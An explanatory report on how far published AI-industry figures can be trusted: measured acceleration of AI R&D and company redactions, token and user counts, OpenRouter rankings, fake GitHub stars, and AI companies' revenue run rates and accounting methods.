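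The difference between 97% and 15% may be mostly due to the choice of problem. Agents are good at improving a score they can measure quickly and often, which some research problems allow. But Anthropic picked the example it published, while Epoch AI chose its problem without knowing whether a success would suit the developer. None of these tests covers the newest models released in November, so results from July or October may already understate what agents can do.

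### What evaluators inside the companies can publish

An evaluator with access to a company's internal records can measure something closer to what forecasters want to know. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, conducted about 15 interviews, and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

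METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress that would have taken six years at the old rate would take more than four and a half years at 1.3 times that rate and two years at 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

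The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate had barely changed, apart from one jump. The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger with the unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

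METR also saw estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models, which Anthropic redacted. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers must trust its judgment. That is still better than having only Anthropic's word, since METR has criticized the company before and took no payment for the work beyond free use of its models. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

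Such arrangements are becoming more common. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements that let METR and three other organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms give evaluators more freedom than METR had in June 2026, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that requirement at the time.

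### Reasons to report high and reasons to report low

Investors have reason to like a high figure. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the share filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. A company with such a plan benefits from showing that the loop is already closing. A false number in a share filing could bring lawsuits, but a true number that readers misinterpret carries much less risk. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid automation supports that argument.

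A high figure can also bring a company unwelcome duties. Regulators might respond to it, and developers' own safety policies contain thresholds for AI that speeds up research. OpenAI, for example, decides whether each model reaches a "High" level of AI self-improvement, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that no model in that family did.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a company can understate such a figure without writing anything false. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A reader of the public version could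 not tell whether the figure was closer to 1.3 or 1.97.

This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the wording mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By early November, Anthropic itself was saying that drastically faster progress was close, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

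### The four questions for AI's share of the work

The company holds the code, the task records and its agents' activity logs. An embedded evaluator can examine them, but the company can limit what the public learns. During METR's assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

An extra line of code takes almost no effort to produce once an AI writes it. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the count. The share of work that AI leads is harder to raise if the ratings are sound, but a company could still raise it by changing the grader or splitting AI-led work into more tasks.

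Companies have many measures to choose from and can publish whichever suits them at the time. Anthropic has promised to report its new measures regularly, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor them. Reporting on a fixed schedule would make it harder for a company to quietly drop a measure that stops rising, as long as the measure's definition doesn't change.

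The best independent check on these reports is how fast public models improve on tests that outsiders run, though that rate can rise for other reasons. Epoch AI found that improvement began to accelerate in April 2024. Claude wrote at most a few percent of Anthropic's code then, so AI-written code there can hardly have caused the acceleration. A further acceleration that growth in computing power could not explain would be stronger evidence.

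## User counts, token counts and open-source popularity

AI companies publish figures on how many users they have and how many tokens their models process. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of a word on average, that a model reads or writes. For open-source software, a common measure of popularity is the number of stars that programmers give a project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

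### What Google's token count measures

In his speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive calls tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption (Pichai, 2026). Google's monthly total rose from 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion tokens in a year. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives two intermediate figures.

| Date | Tokens per month | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
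|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | 104% |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 7% |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 14% |

The first jump may have been less sudden than it looks. Interconnects (2025), a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, dates the 480 trillion figure to April, which would mean growth of 43% a month over two months.

A token total combines three quantities:

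tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request.

If people make only 50% more requests than a year ago but the model uses five times as many tokens on each, total token use is 7.5 times as high.

Tokens per request have gone up because reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version, and concludes that Google's total mostly measures computing load. But the 17-fold increase can't be typical of everything Google runs. If it were, a total that grew 6.7 times would mean that requests had fallen by about 60%. In the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, daily requests rose more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million, so each user was making about three times as many requests. Google has not published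 comparable figures for its other products, so outsiders can't tell how much of the overall growth came from longer answers.

Some tokens come from features that run without a request. Google Search puts short AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the results for many people who only wanted a link. Google also announced agents that work in the background all day after a single instruction. By May, its staff were using more than 3 trillion tokens a day in AI developer tools, six times as many as in March. That is about 90 trillion a month, or 3% of the total if Google includes them.

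Token counts can also understate use. Lambert suspects that Google shows the same AI Overview to thousands of people. If so, the model generates it once and the count misses nearly all the readers.

### The case for watching tokens anyway

Interconnects argues that the growth in tokens reflects real demand. Developers often charge by the token, so they earn more when a model writes more. Every token also takes computing power, so the total helps forecast demand for chips or electricity. It is only a rough guide, because a small model needs far less computing power per token than a large one.

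The number of tokens that customers process directly through Google's API (the interface that lets other companies' software use its models) is a narrower figure that is harder to inflate. Google (2025) put it at 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025. It rose to 10 billion and then 16 billion in the next two quarters, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and to about 22 billion in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). By October it was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

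Pichai put API use at 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, which is about 820 trillion a month, or a quarter of Google's total. API use grew 2.7 times between October 2025 and May 2026, while the total grew 2.5 times. But API use started from a much smaller base, so it accounted for only about 27% of the tokens added in that period. Automatic features in Google's own products could explain much of the rest. Google Cloud's revenue is another check, but a loose one, because Google Cloud sells much besides tokens. That revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), while API tokens rose about 4.6 times.

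### Employees who ran up their token counts

Paying customers can waste tokens too. In 2026, several large companies began to track how many tokens each employee used, and some employees responded by using more than they needed, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were running AI agents on pointless tasks to raise their token counts. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had said these counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching them anyway. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that, to avoid seeming to use too little AI, they had asked it questions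 that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes of features nobody intended to develop.

These accounts are good evidence that some employees inflated their counts, but nobody has measured how many tokens they wasted. Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to a leaderboard at the company. That averages about 700 million tokens, or over 500 million words, for each of its roughly 85,000 workers. No one could read that much in 30 days, so software agents must have processed nearly all of it.

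Amazon closed its leaderboard in May. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in an October memo, one of the company's senior engineers called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity. The engineer added that such measures still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Both statements are plausible, because the people who get the most done with AI may use a lot of tokens even if some of their colleagues inflate their counts.

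The incentive has since reversed at some companies. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T have capped employees' use of AI to save money. A fall in tokens after such a cap would be hard to interpret. If the cap cut padding from 30% of a company's tokens to 10% of the new total, the count would fall by 22% with no loss of useful work. Revenue does not separate useful work from padding either, since the employer pays for both. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that tokenmaxxing increased revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI.

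### OpenRouter's rankings

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. It publishes daily rankings of models by the number of tokens they process, counting both the text users send and the text the models write. It leaves out requests that users keep private and ranks free versions of a model separately from paid ones.

OpenRouter states that none of its rankings "measures users or spend", though people often use them to judge which models are winning customers. For example, customers would spend $2 million on a model that processes 10 trillion tokens at $0.20 per million, but $10 million on one that processes only 1 trillion tokens at $10 per million.

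Free and cheap models rank high. In late October 2026, the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had processed 24.8 trillion tokens in 30 days, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 23.2 trillion. Counting requests instead of tokens also gives different results. In the week of October 19, Tencent received 1.8% of text requests and OpenAI received 18.5%, although Tencent's Hy4 preview and OpenAI's most-used model each processed about 9 trillion tokens in a week around that time.

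OpenRouter also ranks models by weekly growth, and this ranking would be cheap to manipulate. A model needs only a million tokens in the week to qualify, and one reached sixth place with 6.33 million. At a price of $1 per million, those tokens would cost about $6. These figures are not evidence that anyone has bought a place on the list.

OpenRouter's rankings cover only requests that pass through its service, so they miss customers who buy directly from a developer and people who run models on their own computers. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that this is why small models seemed to be losing share in a report based on OpenRouter's data. The objection is sound, although Mozilla.ai has an interest in raising it because it offers a tool for tracking local use.

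### What counts as a user

The most-quoted user figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counts users by the week and Google by the month. OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

| Product | Users | Counting period | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
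| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | Week | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Month | October 2026 |
| AI Mode in Google Search | Over 1 billion | Month | May 2026 |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | Over 2.5 billion | Month | May 2026 |

A product's monthly user count is at least as high as its weekly count. Suppose 40 million people use a chatbot every week and another 60 million use it once every four weeks. The chatbot then has 100 million monthly users but only about 55 million in a typical week. ChatGPT's real lead over the Gemini app is therefore probably larger than 1.2 to 1.

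News reports sometimes omit the period over which users are counted. BNN Bloomberg's headline *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) does not give one, and Xinhua wrote only that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users.

Companies usually count users by account or device, so someone with a work account and a personal one may count as two users, while a family that shares an account may count as one. Overcounting is probably more common for a product that offers free accounts.

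The largest user counts come from adding AI to an existing product. AI Overviews reached 2.5 billion people because they already used Google Search, and a person can become a "user" just by searching for something. That figure is inflated if read as the number of people who chose to use AI. The Gemini app's figure is closer to that number, since people have to open the app.

Growth rates are uncertain because companies tend to announce round numbers at times of their choosing. OpenAI announced 1 billion users at the end of July and 1.2 billion on November 2, which is growth of about 6% a month. But IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports in its headline that ChatGPT gained those 200 million users in two months, which would be nearly 10% a month. A month after the November announcement, OpenAI was still saying "over 1.2 billion", which could mean that growth had stopped or that it had continued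 but not yet reached 1.3 billion.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI does not simply invent its totals. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported on internal data that showed ChatGPT just short of a billion weekly users in late July, shortly before the public announcement. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025, and a company willing to make up users would probably not have missed its own target by seven months.

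### Surveys, payments and web traffic

Researchers can check a user count with a survey, without the company's help. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU. If each were a different person, they would be about 35% of the population of 450 million, and about that share of respondents should report using it. A result of 20% would suggest that many of the users are duplicates or bots. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, or 13 million people, so researchers could detect only large errors. People also forget what they used last month, and many may not know whether a chatbot searched the web.

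Survey answers also depend on who is asked. A reader commenting on Lambert's article cites a McKinsey survey from early 2025 in which executives estimated that 4% of their employees used AI for at least 30% of their work. According to the reader, the true share was about three times as high.

Payment records, such as those of companies that issue business credit cards, are harder to inflate because each fake customer costs money. But they exclude AI that comes as part of other software and everyone who uses a free version, which is over 90% of ChatGPT's users by OpenAI's figures. Payments are probably a better sign of how much people value the product. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. By December, weekly users had risen by about a third and paying users by about 70%, if both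 totals include business users.

Estimates of web traffic include free users as well, but they count visits rather than people and usually miss phone apps and API use. Two traffic services can give very different estimates for the same site. These estimates are more useful for checking whether use is growing or shrinking than for measuring its size, but users moving from the website to the app would look like a decline in use.

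### Fake stars on GitHub

A star on GitHub works like a bookmark or a "like". Programmers use stars to choose software, and some investors use them to choose startups. Sellers offer stars for $0.10 to $2.00 each.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this market. Its approach is the closest equivalent in software to the network methods that researchers used on Polymarket, and it is possible because GitHub publishes which account starred which project and when. The study searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two patterns.

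An account fits the first pattern, low activity, if it starred one project, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and then did nothing else. Many honest newcomers behave this way, so the researchers considered only projects with at least 50 suspicious stars, a typical minimum order from a star seller.

The second pattern is accounts acting in lockstep. The method flags groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. That much overlap is unlikely among strangers, though a few friends may well star the same project in the same month. A seller could avoid detection by delivering the stars more slowly, but customers expect them within hours or days.

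The two patterns flagged 6.0 million stars, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep pattern. Some belonged to popular projects that had probably not bought any, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects where suspicious stars made up at least 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

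Those stars were only about 1% of all stars, but they were concentrated in a small number of projects. In July 2024, 16.7% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had run a fake-star campaign.

#### How reliable the method is

The researchers tested the method on a known malware campaign that had used suspicious accounts to promote 847 projects. The method detected 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts.

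About 90% of the flagged projects had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of other projects with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that most of the flagged projects were illegitimate, but GitHub may have removed many of them for spreading malware or pirated software rather than for buying stars. The low-activity pattern was a weak signal on its own, since only 14% of the projects it flagged without the extra filter had disappeared.

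He and colleagues warn against using the results to accuse individual projects. Even if the method were right 99% of the time, it would have wrongly flagged about 180 projects.

#### What the study found about AI projects

Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that were probably malware. The researchers categorized several hundred flagged projects that were still online. AI projects made up 16.6% of these, more than any other category except spam and malware. Many of the AI projects belonged to startups or accompanied academic papers. AI projects also accounted for 25 of the 78 flagged projects that had appeared on GitHub's trending list.

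The study's proportions imply that roughly 270 of the 1,783 surviving projects were about AI. This shows that some AI projects' star counts were inflated, although someone other than the owner could have bought the stars. It does not show that AI projects are more likely than others to have fake stars, because the study did not measure what share of ordinary projects were about AI. The data also end in 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI software.

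Buying stars seems to work poorly. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was followed by a 0.07% increase in real ones the next month, about a fifth of the increase that followed a 1% rise in real stars. After two months, the effect turned slightly negative. Owners who buy stars may also neglect their projects, so the purchases may not have caused the decline.

The number of other projects that depend on the code is a better measure of adoption. Of the 738 software packages the study linked to flagged projects, 70% had no other package that depended on them, even though the median package had 380 stars. The study doesn't compare them with unflagged packages of similar popularity, many of which may also have no dependents. Still, an investor who sees thousands of stars and no dependents should ask who is using the software.

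### The four questions for usage and popularity

| Figure | Who holds the raw record? | Cost of one more fake unit | Can the reporter choose what appears? | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's token total | Google | A little computing power | Yes, including which products count | Customers' spending on its API |
| OpenRouter's rankings | OpenRouter | Nothing for a free model | Developers cannot, but users can keep requests private | Spending on each model |
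| Active users | The company | Almost nothing for a free account | Yes, including the period and the definition | Surveys and payment records |
| GitHub stars | GitHub, with public copies | $0.10 to $2.00 | No | Other projects that depend on the code |

User counts are the hardest of these to check, because the company holds the records and decides who counts as a user. This may improve in the EU, because the audits required under the Digital Services Act cover the duty to publish user numbers. An auditor could find out how OpenAI handles duplicate accounts and bots in its European figure, and the answer would probably apply to its worldwide figure too.

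## Revenue run rates of AI companies

Revenue should be harder to inflate than user counts, because each customer has to pay. But AI companies often announce expected revenue instead of revenue received, and the counting method can change the figure by billions of dollars.

### One start-up, three figures

Software companies have traditionally reported annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions their customers are paying for now. Contracted recurring revenue also counts contracts that customers have signed but are not yet paying for. Palazzolo describes it in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* as revenue that could come in once the start-up delivers its product. Run-rate revenue is all the sales from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year, including sales that are unlikely to repeat.

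Suppose a start-up sells AI software to law firms, and its subscribers pay $100,000 a month. Other firms have signed contracts worth $200,000 a month that begin next year. Last month the start-up also earned $150,000 from a one-off project.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring revenue | $100,000 × 12 | $1.2 million |
| Run-rate revenue | ($100,000 + $150,000) × 12 | $3.0 million |
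| Contracted recurring revenue | ($100,000 + $200,000) × 12 | $3.6 million |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the last figure is three times the first. If half of the new contracts fall through before they begin, contracted revenue drops to $2.4 million, although no paying customer has left.

Contracts with rising prices widen the gap between reported and actual revenue. A customer might agree to pay $10,000 in the first year, $100,000 in the second and $1 million in the third. A start-up that reports this as $1 million of recurring revenue is counting money it will not receive for two years, and the customer may be free to cancel before then.

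Investors in online software had standard ways of calculating recurring revenue. Anna Barber, a partner at the venture capital firm M13, told Fortune (2025) that recurring revenue used to be "a lot harder to fudge" because people agreed on what the terms meant. Many AI companies charge by use, and this revenue doesn't fit the old definition well because a customer can spend heavily one month and nothing the next.

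### Contracts reported as revenue

In April 2026 Scott Stevenson, the founder of the AI company Spellbook, called contracted recurring revenue "a huge scam in AI startups". *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics* (lesbarclays) says he was frustrated that some companies count future payments, often due late in a contract, as current recurring revenue. Eight days later Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, published definitions of the different revenue measures. *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* (Walker, 2026) recommended these definitions to founders who wanted to avoid overstating their numbers. In late October, *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reported that founders and investors were questioning whether companies clearly separate active business from contracts that have not yet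 produced sales.

These complaints do not show how common the practice is. Arnon's *Contracted ARR considered harmful* recounts a TechCrunch investigation of one case, 11x, a start-up whose software automates sales work. TechCrunch found that 11x had reported nearly $10 million of recurring revenue, but only about $3 million came from contracts that lasted beyond a three-month trial. The rest was never recurring in the ordinary sense. ZoomInfo, which 11x listed as a customer, had tried the product for a month and left.

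11x replied that it had used contracted recurring revenue and that its investors knew. If so, it did not deceive those investors, but the figure could still mislead employees, customers and anyone who saw only the headline number. Existing investors also have little reason to correct an impressive figure, because it may raise the price the next investors pay.

### How the large developers calculate a run rate

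Anthropic calculates its run rate in two parts, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). It multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. If usage sales were $2 billion in 28 days and subscriptions brought in $400 million a month, the run rate would be

13 × $2 billion + 12 × $0.4 billion = $30.8 billion.

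OpenAI's method is similar, according to The Decoder.

An unusually good month can inflate a run rate. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the run rate of ChatGPT's advertising business at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a big day for online shopping, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. If the higher pace lasted for one month and then returned to the earlier one, a full year would bring in only about $2.1 billion. Friar gave both figures, but a reader who saw only the $3 billion could not allow for the season.

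A run rate can also greatly underestimate future revenue. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Anthropic's run rate at $14 billion in February 2026, and the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was more than twice that.

### Gross and net revenue

In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high. Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*, attributes the claim to how Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which resell its models. Anthropic was then reporting a run rate of $30 billion, so the alleged excess was more than a quarter of it.

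Suppose a customer buys $100 of a developer's AI services through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. The developer records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under gross accounting, or $80 of revenue under net accounting. Its profit is the same either way, but its revenue is 25% higher under gross accounting.

How much of a sale a developer should record as revenue depends on its role. A principal, which sells its own service, records the full price, while an agent, which arranges a sale for someone else, records only its share. A supermarket is the principal when it sells bread, while a website that books hotel rooms is usually an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, says the developer's role depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

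Anthropic considers itself the principal when a customer buys its models through a cloud provider, so it counts the full price as revenue. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and counts only its own share. US accounting rules permit both treatments, and McKenna notes that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

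The choice matters much more when the developer keeps only a small part of the price. Semafor reports that OpenAI receives 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend on its models through a cloud partner. A $100 sale therefore adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue, but would add $100 under Anthropic's method.

### Was it really $8 billion?

Semafor's source said the two methods differed by up to $8 billion, but based that figure on how much OpenAI would add to its own run rate if it counted gross revenue. If OpenAI counts 20 cents of each dollar of sales through partners, adding $8 billion would require about $10 billion of those sales, of which it was already counting $2 billion. The figure would not measure how much Anthropic's run rate would fall if Anthropic counted net revenue.

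Axios later reported a direct estimate from a person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who said that switching to net revenue would lower the company's figure by 6% to 10%. The various estimates lead to different rankings when applied to the April run rates, including the $24 billion that Gizmodo gives for OpenAI.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | $30 billion | $24 billion |
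| Anthropic changed to net, by OpenAI's estimate | $22 billion | $24 billion |
| Anthropic changed to net, 6% to 10% lower | $27 to $28 billion | $24 billion |
| OpenAI changed to gross, by Semafor's figure | $30 billion | Up to $32 billion |

The 6% to 10% estimate is more plausible than OpenAI's. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* reports that Anthropic's revenue-sharing payments make up roughly a tenth of its projected revenue, and that Amazon received about half of the gross profit on sales made through Amazon. If running the models costs $40 of every $100 sold, Amazon would receive half of the remaining $60, or $30. On those terms, Anthropic would have to make about 90% of its sales through cloud partners for its run rate to be $8 billion too high.

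OpenAI is Anthropic's rival and presumably had not seen its contracts. But the lower estimate comes from an anonymous source close to Anthropic, so neither figure is independent. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* says private companies' methods are so opaque that their recurring revenue figures are easy to attack.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI also reports its revenue before deducting the 20% share it gives Microsoft. This may be proper for products that OpenAI sells directly, but deducting the share would lower a $24 billion run rate by up to $4.8 billion. Someone who wants to know how much money each developer keeps would have to adjust both companies' run rates.

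### What Anthropic's share filing settled

Before October 2026, outsiders had to rely on the run rates that Anthropic announced. Willison argued in May that these were trustworthy because Anthropic had included them in its fundraising announcements. Lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and the real numbers would come out when the company sold shares to the public. This is a good argument that Anthropic didn't invent sales, but a company can raise its run rate without lying by defining the term generously.

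Anthropic filed its accounts with the SEC on October 26. An outside auditor must check the annual accounts in such a filing. That check and the risk of lawsuits make the figures harder and riskier to inflate, but do not guarantee that they are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Figures for part of a year, including all the 2026 figures, usually receive a lighter review than a full audit.

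*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first. Multiplying each quarter's revenue by four allows comparison with the earlier run rates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rates reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $18.8 billion | $14 billion in February |
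| Second | $11.6 billion | $46.4 billion | $30 billion in April, $47 billion in May |

Anthropic's run rate passed $50 billion on June 1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Second-quarter revenue beat Anthropic's projection of $10.9 billion and was about what one would expect from a run rate that rose from $30 billion to somewhat more than $50 billion during the quarter. This match is strong evidence that Anthropic had not invented a large part of the sales behind its run rates.

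The comparison also suggests that Anthropic counted cloud sales the same way in the filing as in its run rates. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group had expected the SEC to examine whether Anthropic was the principal or an agent in these sales. If Anthropic had switched to net revenue and OpenAI's estimate had been right, revenue would have been about 27% below what the run rates implied. A switch that lowered revenue by only 6% would be hard to detect in this comparison. Even with the filing, Anthropic's revenue is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because accounting rules still allow the two companies to treat similar sales differently.

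Anthropic's October filing left out third-quarter results, and some critics accused the company of hiding them. Growth had slowed from about 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare full results to the required standard, and he expected them in the next version. As he expected, the later prospectus included the third quarter in its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Investors could see the slowdown by the time the shares began trading on November 19.

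The choice of accounting method affects measured growth less than it affects a ranking of companies, as long as the method stays the same. If revenue grows by 45% a quarter, the estimated 10% excess makes the reported figure reach each level less than four weeks early. Even an excess of $8 billion in a reported $30 billion would make it only about 11 weeks early.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to check because its quarterly figures have come from press reports. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports $10 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of $40 billion. But *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) implies the run rate was already about $50 billion at the end of September. Both figures can be right if the run rate rose from about $30 billion to $50 billion during the quarter. The fourth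 quarter will be a better test because the run rate stayed flat in October and November. If it also stays flat in December, revenue for the quarter should be about $12.5 billion.

### When suppliers finance their customers

Chip and cloud companies sometimes provide the money that AI developers use to buy from them. Suppose a cloud company invests $100 in a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's computing power. The cloud company can report $100 of revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

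As in wash trading, the money returns to where it started and a published figure goes up. But the cloud company has to deliver computing power that might cost it $60 to provide, in return for shares that could become worthless. The developer receives something useful and may use it to build a product that outsiders will buy.

Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, according to Futurum Group. Amazon also plans to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Gizmodo reports, and Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) describes the two companies' new cloud partnership. Some of a supplier's revenue may therefore depend on its own investment, although owning a stake in a customer does not show that any particular purchase was unnecessary.

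A supplier can also help a customer borrow to buy its products. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) describes a company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google and benefits from their sale, guarantees $29 billion of the company's roughly $35 billion debt. If Anthropic stopped paying the lease, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders. The chips are real, but selling them this way is riskier for Broadcom than selling them for cash, and a revenue figure does not reflect that risk.

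Such deals can be reasonable. Carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars, and few people consider those sales fake. A young AI company may have a profitable use for chips long before it can pay for them, and the chip supplier may understand that business better than a bank does. This defense depends on the AI company eventually earning enough from sources other than the supplier to pay its bills.

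According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was only about two thirds of its spending on computing infrastructure, so it needed investors' money to cover the rest. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of computing costs. Because customers were then paying enough to cover those costs twice over, it is unlikely that Anthropic's purchases were just returning investors' money to them. However, its spending commitments for later years are much larger, and its future revenue is uncertain.

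Even without supplier financing, adding up companies' revenues can count the same money twice. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records $100. Amazon might record its $20 share, plus $40 that Anthropic pays it to run the model. The two companies would then report $160 of AI revenue, although the customer spent only $100. Deposit receipts inflate total value locked in much the same way. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic is now listed, so an index of listed companies' AI revenues could include both companies' revenue from this sale.

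### The four questions for revenue

A company's customers, banks and cloud partners hold records that match its own sales records. Auditors can ask to see these records, but most outsiders cannot, so revenue is much easier to verify once a company has to publish audited accounts.

Faking an extra dollar of sales is fairly expensive because real money has to change hands, but faking contracted revenue can cost almost nothing if a friendly customer signs a contract it is free to cancel.

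A private company can choose which measure to publish, which month to base it on and when to announce it, whereas a listed company in the United States has to report its revenue every quarter, including bad quarters. The listed company can also announce a flattering run rate, but readers can soon compare it with its reported revenue.

Cash received from customers is the best check on contracted revenue, because it excludes contracts that nobody pays for. For sales through cloud providers, the providers' payment records would be a good independent check and would also show how much of the price each side kept. Outsiders rarely see those records, so they usually have to wait for audited accounts and compare them with the run rates the company announced earlier.

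## Training compute and data centres

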